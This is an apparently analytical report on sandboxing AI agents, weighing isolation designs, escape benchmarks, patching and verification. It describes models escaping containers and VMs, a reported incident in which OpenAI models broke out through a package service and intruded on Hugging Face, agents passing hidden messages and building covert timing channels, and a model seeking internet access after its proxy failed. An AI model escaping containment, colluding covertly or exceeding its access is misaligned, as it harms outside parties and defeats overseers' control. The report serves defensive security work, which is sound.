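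Anjali and colleagues say that coverage from such small tests is only a hint about security, and the software has changed a great deal since January 2020. The 2026 comparison counted different things but also found that the microVMs make fewer kinds of host system call than gVisor. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) starts from the fact that containers, gVisor and Firecracker all depend on the host's kernel, and studies isolation through the locks that protect shared data in that kernel.

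### Must fidelity and attack surface rise together?

A sandbox design with higher fidelity need not have a larger attack surface. E2B runs a real Linux kernel and makes 13 kinds of host system call under the heavy workload, while gVisor imitates Linux less completely and makes 41. E2B gets its fidelity from code inside the sandbox, which an attacker can take over without gaining control of the host. Adding a programming language or a new file system to the guest can leave the virtual machine monitor unchanged.

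Within one design, fidelity and attack surface usually rise together, at least when a feature has to cross the boundary between guest and host. PCI support, nested virtualization and shared folders all let the guest do more and require the host to process more of its requests. The system call filters also allow more calls than they used to. Firecracker's allowed 36 in the 2020 study and 55 in the 2026 comparison. gVisor's went from 53 to 84, although differences in settings may account for part of that increase. Over a similar period, gVisor added support for only 37 more Linux system calls.

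A real guest kernel does not guarantee complete fidelity either, because the guest depends on what its virtual devices report. In the 2020 file test, Firecracker wrote data much faster than ordinary Linux because it did not force the data onto the physical disk, even though the test flushed the file. A program could have treated its data as safely stored and then lost it if the host crashed. Firecracker also increased the average network round-trip time from 146 to 371 microseconds.

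For an agent that compiles software and runs unfamiliar programs, a microVM with few devices seems best if its monitor has a tight filter and the operator installs patches promptly. gVisor is a strong alternative if the agent's programs run on it, especially where hardware virtualization is unavailable. An ordinary container is harder to justify for hostile code, because that code uses the host's kernel.

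## How hard can a capable agent press on these components?

An agent that only makes mistakes needs less isolation than one that searches its sandbox for flaws. Developers disagree about which to plan for, and the answer affects how much code they can safely expose to an agent.

### Careless agents and determined ones

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for code that agents run on developers' own machines, such as generated shell commands, downloaded scripts and plugins of unknown origin. They argue that containers and microVMs suit this work poorly because they need extra privileges, take time to start and require developers to maintain system images. According to besthub.dev's *Why Traditional AI Agent Sandboxes Fail*, a summary of the case for Sandlock, the main threat in most uses is a harmful command that the model invents or gets from a manipulated prompt.

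Strong isolation does little against such a command, because neither a kernel nor a virtual machine can distinguish a mistaken deletion from an intended one in a folder that the agent may change. Narrow permissions help more. When all of an agent's tools share one container, it needs every permission that any of them needs. Sandlock instead starts a separate sandbox for each tool call, so a tool that fetches web pages can use the network but can't write files. On this view, the host kernel's attack surface matters little because nothing is attacking it, and the agent can have the real kernel's fidelity with little added risk. Even according to besthub.dev, containers and microVMs are worthwhile for cloud services that run strangers' code.

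The opposite view is based on what agents do when a task is hard. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured container service during a hacking exercise and used it to read protected files (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). An outsider who manipulates an agent's prompt can also ask for a long search for flaws instead of a single bad command, so a capable agent that has been misled may be as dangerous as one with hostile aims of its own. Dinaburg, in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), recommends treating such agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled attackers who work on one target for a long time.

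The simple risk model for emulators can express the disagreement. Let λ again be the expected number of exploitable flaws, and let q be the chance that the agent finds and uses any particular one. Then:

P(escape) = 1 − e^(−λq)

In the earlier example, adding Python and JavaScript to an emulated shell raised λ from 0.2 to 0.6. If the agent finds every flaw (q = 1), the chance of an escape rises from 18% to 45%. If it finds only one in twenty (q = 0.05), the chance rises from 1% to 3%. The same two features add much more risk with a determined agent than with a careless one, so the value of q for current models matters a great deal.

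### Eighteen ways out of a container

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks contains a planted weakness with a known exploit. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the container's settings or the program that runs it, and six are in the kernel.

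The agent gets a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and has to read a file outside the container. It is told to escape but not where the weakness is. The file is on the virtual machine that runs the container, so the virtual machine still separates an agent that succeeds from the researchers' own computer.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The large models usually succeeded on tasks that would take a specialist less than half an hour, many of which involved careless settings, such as giving a container too many privileges. At the middle of the five difficulty levels, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both escaped 40% of the time, and neither solved any tasks at the top two levels.

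Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. This trend describes the whole set of tasks, but for a single flaw, a model may fail at every small budget and then succeed at a larger one. A failed attack with a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is safe.

Many attempts cost about a dollar, so repeating them is cheap. If each attempt at a middle-level task had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

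The scores also depend on whether a model keeps trying. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, although it is newer than GPT-5. It stopped using its tools before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, whereas Opus 4.5 never did. Marchand and colleagues suspect a change in training. GPT-5.2 also used language typical of refusals in about 46% of its attempts, so some of the decline may reflect reluctance rather than lost ability. A different prompt might remove that reluctance, so an operator can't safely treat it as inability.

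Within two months of the benchmark's publication, the researchers tested several newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. The token budget was 40 times as large as before, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the longer search. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the agent crashed the sandbox while trying an exploit. In real use, a crash would end the attack and might alert someone, but these failures are little evidence that the model couldn't solve the tasks.

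These results don't measure how likely an agent is to escape a well-maintained container, because the researchers planted the weaknesses and nobody was monitoring the agents. The models also found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended, which is more worrying for operators. Two of these relied on default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine, so even people who specialise in testing sandboxes had made ordinary configuration mistakes.

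Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

### Escapes from virtual machines

SandboxEscapeBench excluded attacks on virtual machines, but Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, tried one in August 2026. Dinaburg asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer, and it succeeded three times:

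- It first used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel.
- After Dinaburg installed all available updates, it used flaws that were already public but whose fixes had not reached the Linux distribution, or that nobody had classified as security problems.
- After Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU from its latest source code, it found several flaws that were previously unknown.

The model worked for hours with little guidance, and Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when an attack froze it. Installing patches promptly is still worthwhile because it removes the easiest routes, but the second escape shows that a fully updated machine can have publicly known flaws.

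This was one person's test of QEMU, which emulates many more devices than Firecracker does. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI's own test agents later escaped from microVMs, which have few devices, by combining several flaws. Fewer devices should still mean fewer flaws, but for a model this capable q is no longer small, so it barely discounts the flaws that remain.

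### Package services and network filters are mediators

An agent can also do harm without leaving its virtual machine. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a microVM by itself doesn't stop code from sending out data, attacking other systems over the internet or using credentials it finds inside. Blocking all network traffic would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't install a missing library, and many programming tasks would fail.

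A common compromise is a package mirror, a server that downloads software packages from the internet and stores copies for the sandboxes. Installing a package from inside a sandbox then works almost as it would on an ordinary computer. To provide this fidelity, the mirror interprets the agent's requests, fetches files on its behalf and processes what comes back, so it is a mediator and its code is part of the attack surface. It also has internet access, which the agent lacks, and often serves many sandboxes at once. An agent that takes over the mirror may be able to reach the internet without exploiting any flaw in the virtual machine.

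A network filter is a simpler mediator. Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service that runs code in Firecracker microVMs, has a filter that checks hostnames against an allowlist, as Claude Code's proxy does. Vercel says the filter rejects a forbidden destination before any data leaves. But InfoQ (2026) points out that an allowlist is not a trust boundary, since package registries, code repositories and other approved services may all offer a route to other destinations.

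In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox. Code in the sandbox could get an approved server to pass data to a server not on the allowlist, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. The filter never handled a connection to the forbidden server, so the traffic looked normal. This resembles the indirect routes around early system call filters. AIR knew of no attacks using the flaw. It said Vercel was still working out how to fix it, and no patch was available when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October.

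### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes through a package service while doing a set of difficult hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through the service, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the exercises.

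Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's help with the investigation. JFrog has since fixed the Artifactory flaw that let the agents out, according to Fortune (2026).

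Agents had already been misusing Artifactory during training in May and June. They left messages there for one another, connecting sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day OpenAI's timeline lists the rebuild. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was.

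OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand but did not run its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning on these exercises. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The incident is strong evidence against the assumption that agents are merely careless. The models attacked an outside company while trying to complete their exercises, though nobody had asked them to and no outsider had manipulated them. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages during the incident.

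But the conditions were unusual. The models were supposed to be hacking something, they had reduced safeguards, and the agents most involved used extremely large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI later found that ordinary ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises by a factor of more than 100. Sandlock's assumptions are therefore more reasonable for a released coding assistant than for a model in a laboratory test.

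Narrow permissions on the real kernel may be enough for a short task on a project with no valuable secrets. They are harder to justify for an agent that runs unattended for hours, because it has more time to search for a way out. They are harder still to justify if the agent handles text from strangers, because a hundredfold reduction in a model's own tendency to attack is weak evidence of what a determined outsider could get it to do.

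### Training on a saved copy of the web

OpenAI no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three layers of containment: sandboxes with few privileges, virtual machines around them, and network controls that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these layers by trying to reach the internet, escape, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI also says it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal settings where they use tools.

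The models instead use what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. They keep their browsers and programming tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Saved pages can reproduce the text of real websites very well, but agents can visit only the pages in the collection. The pages also go out of date, and an agent that submits a form can't change anything on the real site. OpenAI has acknowledged that live access is useful for teaching models to browse, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, but considers it unnecessary for training and most evaluation. OpenAI has not published a measurement of how much worse its agents become at using the live web, so it is unclear how much fidelity is lost.

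The offline world also adds its own code and shared services. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, OpenAI asked test agents in separate microVMs to exchange secrets without a permitted connection, and they did so by timing their use of shared hardware. In another case they used the offline web's store of security certificates, so part of the system that replaced the internet gave them a new way around the isolation. Most of these channels were slow, and OpenAI had usually pointed the agents towards them.

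In the same series of tests, agents found unknown software flaws and ways to escape virtual machines, but no route to the internet that they could easily use while evading the monitors, according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This assurance is limited because it covers only what those models found and depends partly on the monitors. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* notes that some outside connections remain for running and monitoring experiments, and that outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs. Removing those connections would be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that physically separating the data centres would require research teams at sites around the world, and he doubts that the benefit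 would justify the cost.

Low fidelity may encourage an agent to attack. On 20 September, a model in the offline world had to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool returned nothing useful. It tried to reach real search engines, failed, and then got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service. Diario TI reports that monitoring detected this in under 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and a person ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI fixed the flaw by restricting the DNS service to approved requests and adding blocks at two independent layers. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another case, in which an internal OpenAI model kept looking for internet access after its sandbox's proxy failed.

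In both cases, a tool the agent was allowed to use had stopped being useful, and in July the agents had been stuck on exercises that no model had solved. These are a few incidents at one company, but they suggest that leaving out a feature can make agents push harder on the remaining code. A clear refusal is still better than a wrong answer if the agent has an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken or impossible task, ask for clarification or stop.

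## How can the attack surface be reduced without losing fidelity?

Leaving out a feature is the simplest way to shrink an attack surface, but it costs fidelity and may push a capable agent to look for another way through. A developer who keeps the feature can still make it less dangerous. Very roughly:

expected damage = code the agent can reach × flaws per line × damage per flaw

A tenfold cut in any of the three factors cuts the total tenfold. Safer languages, tests and proofs reduce the number of flaws. Separate processes and credential stores outside the sandbox reduce the damage, and narrow interfaces and disposable files reduce what the agent can reach. Most of these measures make the sandbox slower or require more labour, rather than removing features.

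### Safer languages and better tests

Rust prevents most of the memory errors that are common in C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, counted one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. One flaw is very little to base a rate on, and people have had longer to find the flaws in older code. But even five such flaws in the Rust code would leave its rate a thousand times lower.

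About 4% of Android's Rust is in "unsafe" sections like the one behind the Monty escape. If those roughly 200,000 lines had memory flaws at the same rate as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200, so even unsafe Rust seems much safer than C.

Rust does not prevent logic errors, such as a mistake in an access rule. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes one in the Rust version of Codex CLI. The sandbox should have limited writing to the folder where the user started the session, but versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead use a folder that the model had named. An agent could therefore change its own sandbox boundary, then write files and run commands wherever Codex had permission. Only the block on network access still worked. The compiler could not catch this error because the code used memory correctly.

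Fuzzing can find flaws that a language allows, but only if the generated inputs reach them and the test recognises a bad result. Even careful developers can miss many flaws. The developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, write it in Rust, fuzz it continuously and have formally verified part of its compiler. Yet on 9 April 2026 they disclosed 12 security flaws, including two that could let code escape from the sandbox. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the team had found 11 of the 12 in a three-week search with tools based on language models.

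Three of these flaws were in code that passes text from one WebAssembly component to another. The fuzzer checked that valid text arrived correctly but never tested invalid text. One of the two escapes came from a compiler error on ARM processors, where Wasmtime had no continuous fuzzing. Rust protects the compiler's own memory but doesn't check the machine code the compiler produces, which in this case could reach memory outside the sandbox.

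Differential testing can find errors that cause no crash. *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025) says the main obstacle for kernels is the lack of a suitable system to compare with. Developers of mediators rarely have this problem, since they can compare an emulated shell with bash, gVisor with Linux, and Monty with CPython. Every difference is an error in the imitation, so fixing it improves fidelity even if no attacker could exploit it. However, the method can't find mistakes in the sandbox's own rules, because bash has no allowlist to compare with. A test that compares only output would also miss a command that prints the correct result but reads a forbidden file.

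### What a proof covers

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification for every possible input. This is practical mainly for small components, so it helps to put the code that enforces isolation in a small component.

Amazon has done this for its cloud service, AWS. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small Rust component that controls which memory each virtual machine can reach on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. Its developers designed it for verification from the start and produced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. AWS calls this the first formally verified cloud hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), although the engine is only one part of the hypervisor. In principle, the rest of the hypervisor can gain features without weakening the proof, as long as the engine alone controls access to memory.

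Verifying a complete kernel takes far more work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) verifies xv6, a small teaching kernel, with proofs that AI agents helped write. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 per line of code. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor, which the proof had relied on. A program checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to get the specification right. At the same ratio, the 806,318-line host kernel in the coverage study by Anjali and colleagues would need almost 200 million lines of proof.

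Another possible target is the application around the model. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They treat the model as a source of completely arbitrary actions, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The policy is a condition on every step:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here, s is the state before the step, a is the model's action, e is the effect the framework produces and s′ is the state afterwards. The researchers first prove that an idealised framework satisfies its policy whatever actions it receives. They then prove that each step of the modelled framework matches a step of the idealised one, and that the match preserves the policy. Therefore, no sequence of actions can produce a forbidden effect.

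The guarantee assumes that every outside effect goes through the framework's list of actions. This is reasonable for an agent that can only send an invoice or look up an order, but much harder to satisfy if one action is "run this shell command", because the command can have effects the framework never handles. ShellPlan's theorem about effects has a similar gap for programs that execute a project's own code. Moon and Varshney also exclude errors in the Python runtime and the operating system, so they recommend a sandbox underneath.

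A proof can also go out of date. Wasmtime's developers had verified the rules that turn WebAssembly into machine instructions, but they had not updated the formal model for version 32, which introduced the escape on ARM processors. Once they updated it, the verification flagged the same error the language model tools had found. They now plan to run the verification on every change to those rules.

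### Limiting what a takeover gains

Moving risky code into a separate process, as Microsoft and Pydantic did, helps only if that process has few rights. Anthropic's sample container for agents runs without special system privileges or a network connection, and its system files are read-only. It also limits memory to 2 GB and processes to 100. Most of these limits hardly affect ordinary programs, so the loss of fidelity is small.

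For agents that run generated code, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends adding gVisor or a virtual machine. The design is for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many computers. It withholds the token that would let a container send commands to Kubernetes. It also creates a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox could carry secrets or malicious files from one user to the next.

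The main drawback of the extra boundary is that it slows programs down. By Anthropic's estimates, gVisor barely slows pure computation, while simple system calls take about twice as long. Work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* favors full virtual machines and notes that their overhead is often modest compared with the wait for the model.

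An attacker who takes over a sandbox can do more damage if it contains passwords or keys. Anthropic recommends keeping these credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox. For example, an agent uploading code to a repository sends its request without a key. The proxy checks the destination against an allowlist, adds the key and forwards the request. The upload works normally, but even an attacker who controls the whole sandbox can't copy the key.

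The attacker can still use the key through the proxy. If the key allows deleting the repository, the agent can request a deletion, so the key needs narrow permissions. NVIDIA suggests short-lived credentials that cover only the current task.

Encryption complicates this, because a proxy can't add a credential to a request it can't read. The proxy can decrypt the traffic, which keeps ordinary programs working but exposes more of the proxy's code to the agent. Alternatively, the developer can provide a dedicated tool, such as a git service outside the sandbox that makes the authenticated connection itself. That interface is narrower, but someone has to write one for each service. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. If the sandbox has no other route to the network, those programs fail, which reduces fidelity but not security.

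### Limiting what the agent can reach

A feature that is off by default exposes only the operators who turn it on. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), Firecracker's PCI flaw affected only people who had enabled PCI. An attacker also needed administrator rights in the guest, and running code on the host required unusual conditions such as a custom guest kernel. Without PCI, disk and network access may be slower, but the guest still has both.

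Developers can also limit which host functions the agent's code can call. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes ordinary Scala code, and a compiler checks all of it before any of it runs. The code can use only the functions and data available at that point in the surrounding program. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. Many systems would reduce the balance before noticing the error. LACUNA rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100.

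An optional check tracks which files, connections and tools the code may use. A malicious document can still mislead the model, but the model's code gains no new permissions. LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks in a benchmark of tool use, about as many as an ordinary agent. This suggests that narrow access need not greatly reduce the number of tasks solved when the tools suit the task, but it is weak evidence about agents that need to run arbitrary programs. The approach also adds the compiler and the runtime to the trusted computing base.

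Disposable copies of files let an agent work normally without changing the originals. The copies should leave out passwords and keys. An overlay lets the developer inspect the agent's changes and apply or discard them. Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock also offers reversible file changes.

Applying the changes is the dangerous step, because some project files contain instructions for other programs. NVIDIA singles out agents' configuration files, which can define commands that later run outside the sandbox. It recommends that agents never change these files, even with the user's approval.

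### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose 10% of attempts defeat one layer of protection and 5% defeat another. The chance of defeating both is:

P(both) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If 10% of attack attempts defeat one layer and 5% defeat a second, stronger layer, the share that defeats both depends on how the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the share is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 5 in every 1,000 attempts. If every attempt that defeats the stronger layer also defeats the weaker one, the share is 5%, or 50 in every 1,000, and the weaker layer adds no protection.

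Real layers are often only partly independent. Suppose one shared weakness defeats both layers in 2% of attempts, and the layers otherwise fail independently. About 2.2% of attempts then defeat both, more than four times the rate for fully independent layers. The shared weakness causes almost all of these failures, so removing it would help much more than improving either layer separately.

Even with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, an agent that makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The layers therefore work best with monitoring that stops the agent after its early failures.

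Red Hat tested two layers, OpenShell and Kata Containers, in July 2026. OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, which filters network connections and restricts file access. Kata Containers gives each container its own kernel in a small virtual machine. The researchers tried to send secrets to an outside server, and separately used a Linux flaw (CVE-2026-31431) to corrupt a file that several containers shared.

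| Attack | Kata Containers only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out secrets | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Corrupting a shared file | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The layers complement each other well, but the researchers chose one attack for each layer's gap and didn't try to combine the attacks. In the combined setup, OpenShell's network filter runs inside the virtual machine, on the same guest kernel as the agent. An agent with a working exploit for that kernel might disable the filter and send the secrets out, because Kata Containers doesn't filter traffic. Anthropic's design for virtual machines avoids this by putting the proxy on the host and giving the guest no other network connection.

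Several things can make two layers fail together:

- They share a kernel. Linux's file restrictions, its system call filters and an ordinary proxy process all depend on the kernel beneath them, so one kernel flaw can defeat all three.
- They share code. Two command checkers that use the same parser, as Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI do, would make the same parsing mistakes.
- They share data. gVisor doesn't always make private copies of the host's files, according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*.
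- One layer can switch off the other. Codex's "allow" rules do this when they let a command run outside the sandbox.

An agent may also be able to switch off a layer. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote verified checking programs while protective tools ran under the agents' user account. The tools stopped the attacks the researchers tested but could not rule out an agent deliberately disabling them.

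*Airlock* (2026) separates the layers with hardware. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and the processor protects the supervisor's memory even from the host's operating system. This is meant to keep the policy checks and logs working after an agent has taken over both its sandbox and the host's operating system. It works only if the processor's protection has no usable flaws and the supervisor processes the agent's requests safely.

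### Fuzzing and patches in five products

A good design can become unsafe if nobody tests it or installs its fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined testing and patching in five products in May 2026.

| Product and its main component | Public fuzzing of the component | How current the component was |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Continuous, with public results | No delay |
| Daytona, runc | Two narrow tests on an outside service | Up to date through Docker |
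| Microsandbox, libkrun | None | Updates every one to three months |
| E2B on the operator's own servers, Firecracker | None | Same version for 399 days |
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | 18 tests, which the project compiles but doesn't run continuously | Same version for at least 471 days |

None of the three microVM products combines a separate kernel with continuous public fuzzing. Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker privately, so the table shows only the minimum amount of fuzzing. The escape flaw in Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk was in an area that one of its 18 tests covers. A security researcher found the flaw by hand, but running the test regularly might have found it sooner.

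The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always release a fix on the day they disclose a flaw. gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent flaws 165 to 458 days before disclosure. The long delays in applying fixes came from products that kept using an old version.

A product can go without an update for much longer than it is exposed to a known flaw. Arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, but it had lacked the fix for the virtual disk flaw for about a week and the fix for a data leak for about three months. E2B's default version of Firecracker had lacked the PCI fix for at least 44 days, which matters only if PCI is on. An operator can't assume that a virtual machine is better maintained than a container. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five, but it had every recent fix for runc.

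libkrun's empty record of published flaws is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a component is equally likely to have no serious flaws or five. If researchers have searched so thoroughly that each flaw had a 60% chance of being published, all five would stay hidden only 1% of the time. An empty record would then be strong evidence of safety. If each flaw had only a 5% chance, all five would stay hidden 77% of the time. The empty record would lower the probability that the component is flawed only from 50% to 44%.

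With so little public scrutiny, libkrun is probably closer to the second case. By contrast, Wasmtime's developers published three times as many flaws in one day as in all of 2025 because they had searched harder, and many of the flaws were old. The search found nothing new after its second week, but a stronger model might find more.

### Choosing a sandbox for three agents

An agent that answers questions from a company's internal documents needs accurate output from a few search and text commands, but it doesn't need to install software or save changes. A suitable mediator is an emulated shell with only those commands, running in a separate process inside a restricted container with no network access. Searching opens and closes many files, which is the kind of work gVisor handles most slowly.

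The process should get a read-only copy of only the documents the user may read, so an attacker who takes over the emulator gains little. To reach the rest of the machine, the attacker would also need a flaw in the container or the host's kernel. Such an escape is less likely than the emulated search silently missing a document or a malicious document misleading the agent. Comparing the emulator with real grep on recorded searches would reduce the risk of missed documents, but not the risk from malicious ones.

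An agent that builds software needs much higher fidelity because it has to run compilers, install packages, start test servers and execute whatever code the project contains. A microVM is the best fit, with a system call filter, PCI disabled and its monitor updated promptly. The agent should work on a disposable copy of the project, get packages from a mirror that serves only this project, and reach the code repository through a credential proxy.

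The main remaining risk is that the agent adds malicious code, a reviewer misses it, and the code runs outside the sandbox with the developer's or the customer's permissions. A second microVM would not help with this. The mirror, proxy and virtual devices may also have flaws, but separate processes and narrow credentials should keep one flaw from exposing everything.

The third agent is a new model being tested for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. It needs a real operating system and believable files and services, because missing features can hide an ability or change the model's behaviour. It should also have the strongest containment of the three, because the evaluators encourage it to attack. It would be well suited to a container inside a microVM, running on a dedicated computer with no route to the internet. The evaluators can copy in packages and web pages beforehand so that the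 agent never shares a live service with other sandboxes. The agent's computer should hold no real credentials, and the system that monitors and stops the agent should run on separate hardware.

This setup has no live internet access, so the test may underestimate what the model could do with it. The microVM may also have unknown flaws, and a shared kernel weakness could defeat the container and the monitor together. The separate computer limits what the agent could reach if it escaped in either way. When the evaluators take out the results, they should treat every file the agent wrote as hostile, including its logs.
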